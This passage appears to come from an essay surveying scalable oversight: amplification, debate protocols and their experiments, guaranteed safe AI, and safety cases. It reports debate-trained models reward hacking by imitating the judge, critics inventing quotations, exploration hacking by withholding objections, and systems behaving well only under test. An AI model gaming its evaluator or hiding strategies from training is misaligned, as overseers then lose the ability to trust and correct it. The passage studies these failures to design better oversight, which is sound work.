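Checkable rewards are therefore a strong reply to the claim that no training signal can take a system beyond human ability. They don't refute conclusions 3 or 4, which are about preference data, and they leave much of alignment to human judgement. They may also make that judgement harder. As training against a checker moves a policy away from its starting point, preference labels collected on earlier answers cover the new ones less well. One mathematician told NPR that the Navier-Stokes paper "is not written for humans". Developers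 could collect new labels on how clearly the model explains such proofs, but evaluators would first have to understand the proofs.

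## Judging answers with an assisted evaluator

Someone who can't judge a 166-page proof as a whole may still be able to judge one line of it if something directs them to the right line. An *amplified evaluator* is a human evaluator who gets this kind of help from AI systems or from a procedure. *Scalable oversight* is the wider problem of supervising systems that people can't check unaided.

Theorems about amplified evaluators compare the trained system's answers with the verdict people would reach if they could examine every part of an argument, rather than comparing the system with a policy that the data covers. These theorems have no coverage coefficient, so premise 2 does not apply to them directly. They instead require conditions on the argument, the judge and the training.

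### Amplification

*Iterated amplification*, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, builds a capable evaluator out of easy questions.

1. A person receives a question that is too hard to answer directly and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
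4. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly.
5. The process repeats with the improved model, which can now help with harder questions.

Suppose the first model can handle only single steps, and a person can combine two answers. The model can handle two steps after one round, four after two rounds and about a million after 20, although nobody judges a million-step answer.

Mistakes grow in the same way. If the first model gets 1% of single steps wrong, and every step has to be right, the model after seven rounds will get about 72% of 128-step problems wrong, even if people combine the answers perfectly.

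### A debate over a million steps

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in the same year. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and training rewards the one a judge picks as the winner. Suppose one system, Alice, claims that a calculation of 1,048,576 steps shows a bridge design is safe, and the other, Bob, disagrees.

1. Alice states what the intermediate results were at the midpoint of the calculation.
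2. Bob picks the half that he thinks contains a mistake.
3. They repeat this within the chosen half.
4. After 20 rounds, one step remains, and a human checks it.

If Alice's conclusion is wrong, at least one half must contain a mistake, so a Bob who knows the correct midpoint can always pick a faulty half. If Alice is honest throughout, every path ends at a valid step. At a minute per step, a person would need more than eight working years to check the whole calculation, but the debate takes only one minute of human time.

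### The evaluator that defines the answer and the one that runs

The full check is an *idealized evaluator* that defines what counts as a correct verdict, but nobody ever carries it out. The debate is an evaluator that developers can run, and it supplies the reward during training.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction explicit. Its idealized evaluator, M, constructs every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges decide every path. Because nobody can check the answers of a system trained by debate directly, developers who want to trust it must show that its answers match those of a slightly perturbed M, and that such answers are mostly true.

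A theorem can support the match without showing that M is right. Buhl and colleagues give two ways M could be wrong. Some truths may be knowable only through experience with many examples, such as a scientist's sense of which project is promising, and there may be no chain of small arguments that establishes them. An argument could also use a word in two different senses, and judges who see only single steps would miss the switch.

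M is close to what everyone means by a correct answer when the task is a long calculation. But if the task is to design an institution that should last fifty years, M may be the wrong definition of a correct answer, because it is doubtful that any number of small judgements adds up to the right verdict.

### What doubly-efficient debate proves

Irving and colleagues' original analysis allowed both debaters unlimited computation. Real systems don't have that, so a method that requires it of the honest debater is of little use. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computation.

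Their basic protocol is the halving procedure above. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the calculation is, although the judge's other work grows with the amount of memory the calculation uses. A second version adds *cross-examination*, in which the participants can question separate copies of each debater that cannot coordinate their answers. In this version, Alice writes out all the steps, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one.

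A third version of the debate covers steps that people often disagree about, such as whether a medical study has a serious flaw. Alice predicts what share of people would accept the step. If Bob objects, human raters vote, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to her prediction. The honest side wins at least 60% of these debates, and repeating a debate and taking the majority result is more reliable than holding it once.

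The number of votes depends on a sensitivity $K$. If every human judgement became one percentage point more likely to go a certain way, the probability of the final answer could change by up to $K$ points. The theorem requires a number of votes proportional to $K^2$, and $K$ can be as large as the number of steps in a long chain. The constant factor is also large, so even with $K = 1$, the protocol as written uses about 20 million votes to settle one disputed step. A sharper analysis might reduce this figure. The number of votes is "constant" only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

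The results cover questions for which a model can write out a complete argument that people could check by reading it in full. This includes many long proofs and contracts, but not insights that nobody can justify step by step. Debaters must also be able to predict how people would judge any step.

Human judgement defines the truth in these theorems, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people answer some questions wrongly. They also prove that a winning honest strategy exists, but not that training will find it. This matters because, after training, no human takes part in the debates and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

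### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the bridge example, Bob could tell which half contained the mistake. Beth Barnes described in 2020 how debate can fail when he can't. An *obfuscated argument* contains a flaw that neither debater can locate, even though both may know it exists.

A standard example uses a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that the number is prime. She splits the range of possible factors into two intervals and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can only guess which. The debate will probably end on a small interval that contains no factor, and the judge will then rule for Alice.

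Obfuscated arguments appeared in early experiments without anyone designing them. Doubly-efficient debate avoids them by requiring Alice to write out the full argument, so Bob can check every step. But this gives up much of debate's appeal, which was to examine a small part of an argument without producing all of it.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, now the *prover*, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to estimate how likely the subclaims are to be true, rather than find a flaw.

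Alice then says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and picks a subclaim to examine next. She earns a reward if she correctly predicts the direction in which his estimates are inconsistent from one round to the next. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true and still rates the overall claim as false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, she cannot show that Bob was wrong by much, so she gains little.

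The protocol must also let an honest Alice win. This requires *stability*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't greatly change the conclusion. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. A July 2026 revision corrected this definition because the main theorem in an earlier version contained an error.

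For an argument with $d$ levels, an honest prover can secure an average payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. If $A$ is the prover's strategy and $B$ is a suitable estimator, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{payoff of } A \text{ against } B] \;\le\; \frac{\Pr[A \text{ answers correctly}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. Lying therefore reduces what Alice can expect to earn. A second theorem concerns equilibria in which Alice commits to a strategy, Bob responds as well as he can, and Alice has chosen her strategy with his response in mind. In every near-equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers correctly with probability above $1 - 5\varepsilon$.

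The conditions are much stronger for some arguments than for others. The table compares two arguments, each with at least a million basic claims, for a target accuracy of 95% ($\varepsilon = 0.01$).

| | Both of two halves must be right | Any two of three sound supports are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Stability $\rho$ | 2 | 1.5 |
| Levels $d$ | 20 | 13 |
| Payoff an honest prover can secure | 1 in 2.1 million | 1 in 292 |
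| Share of questions on which each condition may fail | 1 in 210 million | 1 in 29,000 |

The conditions in the last row are that the argument is stable and that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in it. Training must also come very close to equilibrium. For the second argument, this means that neither player could gain more than about 0.00003 by changing strategy.

The method is therefore much better suited to conclusions with overlapping evidence, such as many studies of one drug, than to a long proof that a single error would invalidate. If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker. Their bound on Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level. Going from two subclaims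 to ten multiplies the bound by about 84 million, so each level can have only a few subclaims.

Two debaters may not always be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover protocols for computations that depend on human judgement.

### Experiments with judges

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a model argues for one answer without an opponent. In early tests, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not see. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debate helped weaker judges in this setting, and that selecting more persuasive arguments made the judges more accurate.

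Some of this benefit came from debaters quoting passages that the judge lacked. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic questions in 2024, with no text hidden from the judge, the gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a common cause of wrong verdicts was that human judges ended the debate too early. Some changed their minds and stopped at once, which left the other side no chance to reply.

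*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when debate helps if nothing is hidden. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The table shows how the judge's score changed compared with consultancy. The score gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers.

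| Debater and judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarize the objection instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers can measure both conditions before relying on debate. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

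People may gain more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not improve with consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Even after reading the debate, judges chose the false statement in more than four cases out of ten.

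The same study found mixed results for model judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

A less adversarial format may suit the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by an average of 6.3 points but lowered stronger judges' accuracy by 3.7 and 2.8 points.

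In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap in strength between the overseer and the overseen system grows. They used Elo scores, the system for ranking chess players, to rate models in four oversight games. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but every method became less reliable as the overseen system grew stronger.

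One response is to oversee models in stages. Each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Smaller gaps in capability make each stage more reliable but require more stages, any of which can fail. If five stages each succeed independently 90% of the time, all five succeed 59% of the time.

### Experiments with training

A judge who evaluates ordinary arguments well may still fail once training has optimized the arguments to persuade that judge. An early test, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained debaters against copies of themselves. The fully trained model won 67% of rounds against other versions, compared with 31% for the initial model, and the judge became more accurate.

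Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report the most informative test so far in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the true answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run.

| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
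| Judge also reads a critic's objection | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and true answers, but this was only two percentage points. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued with a critic, whereas without one it fell while the reward kept rising. The model trained without a critic learned to insert text that imitated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions did this before training was a third complete. The critic's stabilizing effect is valuable when developers have no true answers they can use to decide when to stop training.

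In the same experiments, a critic with no word limit won almost every debate by writing long objections. The researchers conclude that debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply to the critic partly made up for the weaker judge.

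They also tried asking the judge which of two solutions was better, as in ordinary preference labelling. During training, the model learned to exploit this judge even faster than a judge that scored solutions one at a time.

Wells and colleagues, also in 2026, found that debate training made a solver more accurate on easier mathematics problems, but critics increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the benefits carry over to tasks without checkable answers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

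### Biased judgements at the last step

Debate greatly reduces what a human has to judge, but someone still has to judge the last step correctly. Suppose people wrongly accept a certain kind of false step, and one step in 10,000 offers a chance to use it. A million-step argument then contains about 100 such chances, and a dishonest Alice needs only one.

Repetition does not remove this error, just as it does not remove the bias in preference labels. Training also rewards Alice for steering the debate toward the steps where people are wrong.

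A jury might help if its members make different mistakes. When Carro and colleagues combined human judges' votes with unequal weights, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. No method of combining model judges significantly improved their accuracy. When similar model judges discussed a case, correct minorities gave up their answer more often than incorrect minorities corrected theirs.

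Agreement between judges can also be misleading. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts as the training signal. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. Training also exposed a weakness shared by judges from three model families. After one round, all three accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted at the start.

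### Finding the winning objection

Debate also needs a critic who finds the flaw during training. Suppose only one step in the bridge example is wrong. Bob reaches it only if he picks the half that contains it 20 times in a row.

| Chance of picking the right half in each round | Chance of reaching the faulty step |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |

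A Bob who always finds the mistake has a coverage coefficient of about a million relative to a Bob who guesses. The question of whether Premise 2 holds therefore arises again for the critic, since training can't reinforce an objection that the critic never makes. Prover-estimator debate reduces the problem for stable arguments. In the example with three supports, developers would need on the order of 200 debates to get a useful training signal.

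A capable model might also withhold an objection on purpose. This would be a form of *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids a strategy so that training does not reinforce it. For example, Bob might never raise a counterargument that he does not want people to know about.

Buhl and colleagues make this an explicit premise of their *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their hypothetical system does AI research inside a company, in a data centre with no outside connection. The case rests on four claims.

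1. Training has brought both debaters close to the best strategies available to them.
2. At that point, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The setting is safe enough that this share of errors cannot cause a disaster.

The first claim requires an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that neither debater is missing a strategy that would earn much more reward. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody knows how to obtain one and call this a "major gap". They prefer this problem to detecting hidden motives directly, because developers can define it in terms of missed reward. But the guarantee is useful only if the reward is sound, since more exploration may also find better ways to exploit biased judgements.

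The fourth claim allows for occasional errors because the system works in isolation and developers regularly reset its data centre, so the argument would not cover a system that could cause a disaster with a single mistake. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that safety cases for AI alignment tend to justify a finished system, whereas established safety engineering considers hazards throughout a system's life.

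One proposed test of exploration holds Alice fixed and keeps training Bob against her. If Alice's reward drops sharply, Bob had been missing good objections. If it hardly changes, that is some evidence that few remain. But her reward would also hardly change if Bob almost never produced the winning objection. Developers could check for this by planting flaws in Alice's arguments and measuring how often Bob finds them, although flaws that people can plant may be easier to find than the ones that matter.

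## Writing the guarantee a beyond-human system would need

Each reply examined so far offers some guarantee, but the guarantees differ in what they promise and to whom. Anyone who wants to compare them, or to demand one from a developer, has to know seven things:

1. The standard that the system must meet, such as a comparator policy or a rule that its answers must obey.
2. The evaluator whose verdict decides whether the system met it.
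3. The tasks and conditions of use, including whether anyone will be trying to make the system fail.
4. The kind of failure, which may be a low average or a single bad answer.
5. The probability, and what it is a probability of.
6. The assumptions.
7. A test for each assumption, with a result that would count against it.

A claim that a model is "aligned with 95% confidence" gives a confidence level but doesn't specify the other parts of the guarantee. The table lists each part for five candidate guarantees.

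| | Offline coverage bound (Huang and colleagues) | Test against a baseline (Thomas and colleagues) | New labels each round (Kim and colleagues) | Checkable reward | Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A policy that the data covers | The baseline's performance | The best policy under the KL penalty | A formal statement or a set of tests | The verdict people would reach by examining the whole argument |
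| Evaluator | Whoever labelled the data | Whoever supplied the recorded rewards | Whoever labels each round | A program, and the people who wrote the statement or tests | People who judge the last step |
| Tasks | Prompts like those in the data | Tasks like those in the records | Prompts like those in training | Tasks that a program can check | Questions with a stable argument |
| Failure | Average reward too far below the comparator's | Average reward below the floor | Policy too far from the target | A wrong answer passes | A wrong answer wins |
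| What the probability describes | An unlucky dataset | A worse policy passing by luck | An unlucky batch of labels | The share of accepted answers that are wrong | The share of questions answered wrongly |
| Main assumption | Labels follow the true reward | Recorded rewards are right | Labels stay right as answers change | The statement or tests match what people meant | People judge single steps correctly, and training comes close to equilibrium |
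| Test | Audit the labels against informed ones | Audit the rewards | Repeat the audit every round | Have experts examine accepted answers | Plant flaws and count how many the critic finds |

A coverage bound with a 5% failure probability is false for at most one dataset in twenty. The 5% is not the share of answers that are bad, and even a true bound limits only the average. Of the five candidates, only a checkable reward lets users test each answer before they act on it.

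### Why an average is too weak

A guarantee that limits the mean loss to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 allows a system to lose 0.01 on each of a million tasks, or to do 990,000 of them perfectly and fail completely on the other 10,000. The difference matters much more if a failure causes an explosion than if it produces a clumsy sentence.

Tightening a bound on average performance until it excludes rare failures is completely impractical. Even with the generous inputs of the earlier worked example, certifying that a policy is at most one millionth worse than its reference policy would take about 4.4 quadrillion labels. For debate, allowing at most one wrong answer in a million requires even the argument with three overlapping supports to satisfy its conditions on all but one question in about 1.5 billion.

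Developers can instead count failures directly. If a system fails on average once in a million tasks, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-10^{-6})^n$. That chance drops to 5% at about three million trials, so showing a rate below one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million trials without a failure. A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million. One million trials without a failure are weak evidence that the rate is below one in a million, because a system with exactly that rate would produce the same result 37% of the time.

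Someone also has to recognize a failure. If an expert needs an hour to judge each answer, three million answers take about 1,500 working years. If experts can't detect a certain kind of failure at all, a clean record is no evidence about whether it occurs.

The trials must also be run under the conditions in which the system will be used. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that completes a million test miles before human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. Attackers can create untested conditions faster. OpenAI and outside testers spent months examining ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system that can tell a test from real use could also behave well only in the test.

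Engineers often avoid enormous trials by combining safeguards. If each of two safeguards misses one failure in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss only one in a million. Testing each one separately takes about 3,000 clean trials. The saving depends entirely on independence. To check it, developers would have to collect about 3,000 cases that got past the first safeguard and show that the second catches them. At a miss rate of one in 1,000, that again takes about three million trials. They can produce such cases deliberately, but these may not resemble real ones. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines the problem of shared failures for alignment techniques. Every technique may fail under some conditions, so a combination protects well only if those conditions differ.

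### Low stakes and catastrophes

A guarantee about average behaviour is enough for some uses. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Then only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. He calls the rest of the problem *handling catastrophes* and says nobody knows quite how to formulate it.

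His formal goal for the low-stakes part is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, to the order of

$$\rho\, k\, \sqrt{T}$$

where $T$ is the number of decisions, $\rho$ is the most that one decision can cost, and $k$ is the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes effect. Suppose a single task is worth at most 1 and the delay is 100 tasks. With the hidden constant set to 1, the average loss is at most 0.1 per task over a million tasks and 0.01 over 100 million. Early mistakes become a smaller and smaller share of the total.

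If one decision can destroy as much value as a million tasks create, $\rho$ is a million. Over 100 million tasks, the permitted loss is then 10,000 times all the value the system could create. Retraining the system after such a decision would be too late to help.

Christiano's argument assumes a perfect objective and is a proof only for convex losses, though he gives informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks. He thinks the low-stakes setting can still be dangerous if people don't understand what the system is doing, because things could get worse in thousands of small steps. This is again the problem of systematic evaluator error, since collecting new labels suits low-stakes work only as long as the labels are right. A commenter on the post considers the low-stakes problem solved in practice. That is plausible for answers people can judge, but it goes well beyond the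 evidence for answers they can't.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues want to replace trials with proof where a single failure would be severe. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically what could result from anything the system does. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks the system or its output against both and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit. The certificate either proves that no violation can occur or gives an upper limit on the probability of one.

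The guarantee doesn't depend on how developers trained the system, so it has no coverage coefficient. Suppose a machine is about to mix 100 grams of chemicals in a sealed vessel. Nobody can predict exactly how much heat they will release, but the energy stored in them limits it to 10 kilojoules, whichever reactions occur. If it takes 2 joules to warm a gram by one degree, the mixture can warm by at most 50 degrees. Starting from 20°C, it can't pass 70°C even if the cooling fails. The verifier can therefore certify that the mixture stays below 80°C, even for a recipe that no chemist would have thought of.

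*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the proposal, calls such a model a *sound overapproximation*. The model may be vague as long as everything in it is true, but vagueness can force the verifier to reject safe recipes. If the limit were 100 kilojoules, the verifier would have to reject the recipe even if the mixture would barely have warmed up.

The certificate depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan of $n$ steps that the verifier has proved safe is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For 100 steps and an $\varepsilon$ of one in 1,000, that is 90%. Keeping the total risk below one in a million requires an $\varepsilon$ of about one in 100 million. Establishing that by testing alone takes about 300 million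 steps without an error. Testing the plan directly would take the same number of steps, in three million trials of 100 steps each. The proof therefore saves effort only when the evidence for the model comes from a source other than such testing, such as well-established physics.

Critics doubt that such evidence exists for the dangers that matter most. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars but proved nothing about the landing itself, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. He adds that proofs about physical machines would be worth a lot of money, so we should already see some if they were practical. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds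 objects that the approach just replaces the original problem with that of showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

The co-author replies that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system when they diverge. Monitoring works well for the overheating vessel, because the temperature rises before anything bursts, but it helps little when harm is the first sign that the model is wrong.

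*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work in which agents learned models from data, with measurable error, and used them for guaranteed safe policy improvement. But a small error on familiar data doesn't ensure a small error on the unfamiliar plans of a system that surpasses people. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, adds that even an accurate model doesn't make a system safe, because errors can also enter through its memory, planning or execution. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities but acknowledges that models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct".

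*Epistemic Traps* (2026) criticizes the framework for ignoring false beliefs the AI system itself may hold, and proposes calling a system safe only if all the behaviours that persist in the long run are safe. This criticism is weaker if the verifier uses its own world model and checks every output. The proposed definition is also too weak on its own for severe failures, because a single action can be disastrous even if the behaviour doesn't persist.

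The safety specification is just as hard to obtain. Dalrymple and colleagues rank methods of specifying safety from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete account of everything people might want. Having a pool of people judge safety by their intuitions and preferences is level 1. They argue that learning a reward function from people doesn't yet solve the problem either, because most data fits several reward functions, no matter how much is collected, and the results depend heavily on assumptions about how people choose. A proof that used a learned reward as its specification would also certify any behavior the reward wrongly favors.

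### Safety cases

Developers rarely have a proof of everything, so they need a way to combine the proofs they have with tests and engineering judgement. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends the safety case, which is already used in aviation and nuclear power and is the kind of argument that the debate sketch in the previous section makes. A safety case typically divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on evidence, which lets a critic attack the assumptions one at a time. But the format doesn't strengthen the evidence, so a well-organized case can still rest on a guess.

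OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

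Most of the guidelines concern procedure. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each case, with any one of them able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the company recommends tamper-proof records of what agents do and regular attempts to break out of its own sandboxes, and that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy, whereas OpenAI's review comes earlier, while training can still be stopped.

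OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next. The company relies on several layers of protection and says the Hugging Face incident in July showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. Adding layers helps, but how much depends on whether they fail independently.

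The probability is harder to find. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Two reviewers can agree on every fact in the evidence and still disagree about whether the safeguards meet that standard.

A safety case also needs an expiry condition, because evidence about one model may not apply to a more capable one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far systems may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards required before a model passes each limit. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They would set the limits partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's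 chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become too capable for its safety case to apply without crossing a limit.

### A specification for a chemistry assistant

A hypothetical assistant designs ways to make new drug candidates. A chemist asks for a molecule with certain properties, the assistant proposes one and a recipe for making it, and a machine carries out the recipe with up to 100 grams of material. The assistant often finds recipes that no chemist would have found. Three of its possible failures need separate specifications.

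| | Wasteful recipe | Overheating | Toxic product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | On average, as good as an expert team's recipe | The mixture stays below 80°C | Every product is below a stated toxicity |
| Evaluator | Measurements of yield, and chemists' preferences about cost and convenience | Temperature sensors | Toxicologists for known substances; **missing** for substances that nobody has tested |
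| Tasks and conditions | Requests like those in the data | Approved sealed vessels | All requests, including disguised ones; **missing**: a sample of what future attackers will ask for |
| Failure | A low average | Any single run above the limit | Any single product above the limit |
| Probability | At most a 5% chance that the average is worse than stated | Below one in a million runs | Below one in a million requests; **missing**: a way to show it |
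| Assumptions | The chemists' labels are right on average | The energy limit is correct and the machine uses the stated quantities | **Missing**: a model that reliably limits the toxicity of a new molecule |
| Test | Carry out a sample of the recipes | Measure the heat from deliberately extreme mixtures | Hide some known toxins from the checker and see whether it flags them; **missing**: a test for unknown kinds of toxicity |

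Preference data is useful for the first failure. A failed batch wastes a day's work, chemists soon see the yield, and developers can retrain the assistant on the results. The situation is low-stakes in Christiano's sense, so a guarantee about the average is the right kind.

Ruling out overheating requires the proof described earlier, because testing alone would take far too long. A laboratory that ran 100 recipes a day would need about 82 years to complete three million. The energy limit applies to familiar and unfamiliar recipes alike, so it still holds when the system goes beyond human chemistry. The developers would also need a separate limit for gas pressure and good evidence that the machine follows the recipe when measuring ingredients.

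For toxic products, neither approach is enough. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. Dickson points out that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A commenter on his article replies that the original proposal was narrower: a synthesis machine could be proven not to make certain listed pathogens. The same kind of proof would work for a list of known toxins, but a system that invents molecules can produce a toxin that isn't on the list.

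The developers could fill most of the gaps by narrowing the conditions of use. If the machine made only substances toxicologists had already tested, the evaluator would exist and the verifier could check each product against a list. The assistant could then find better ways to make existing drugs, but couldn't make new ones.
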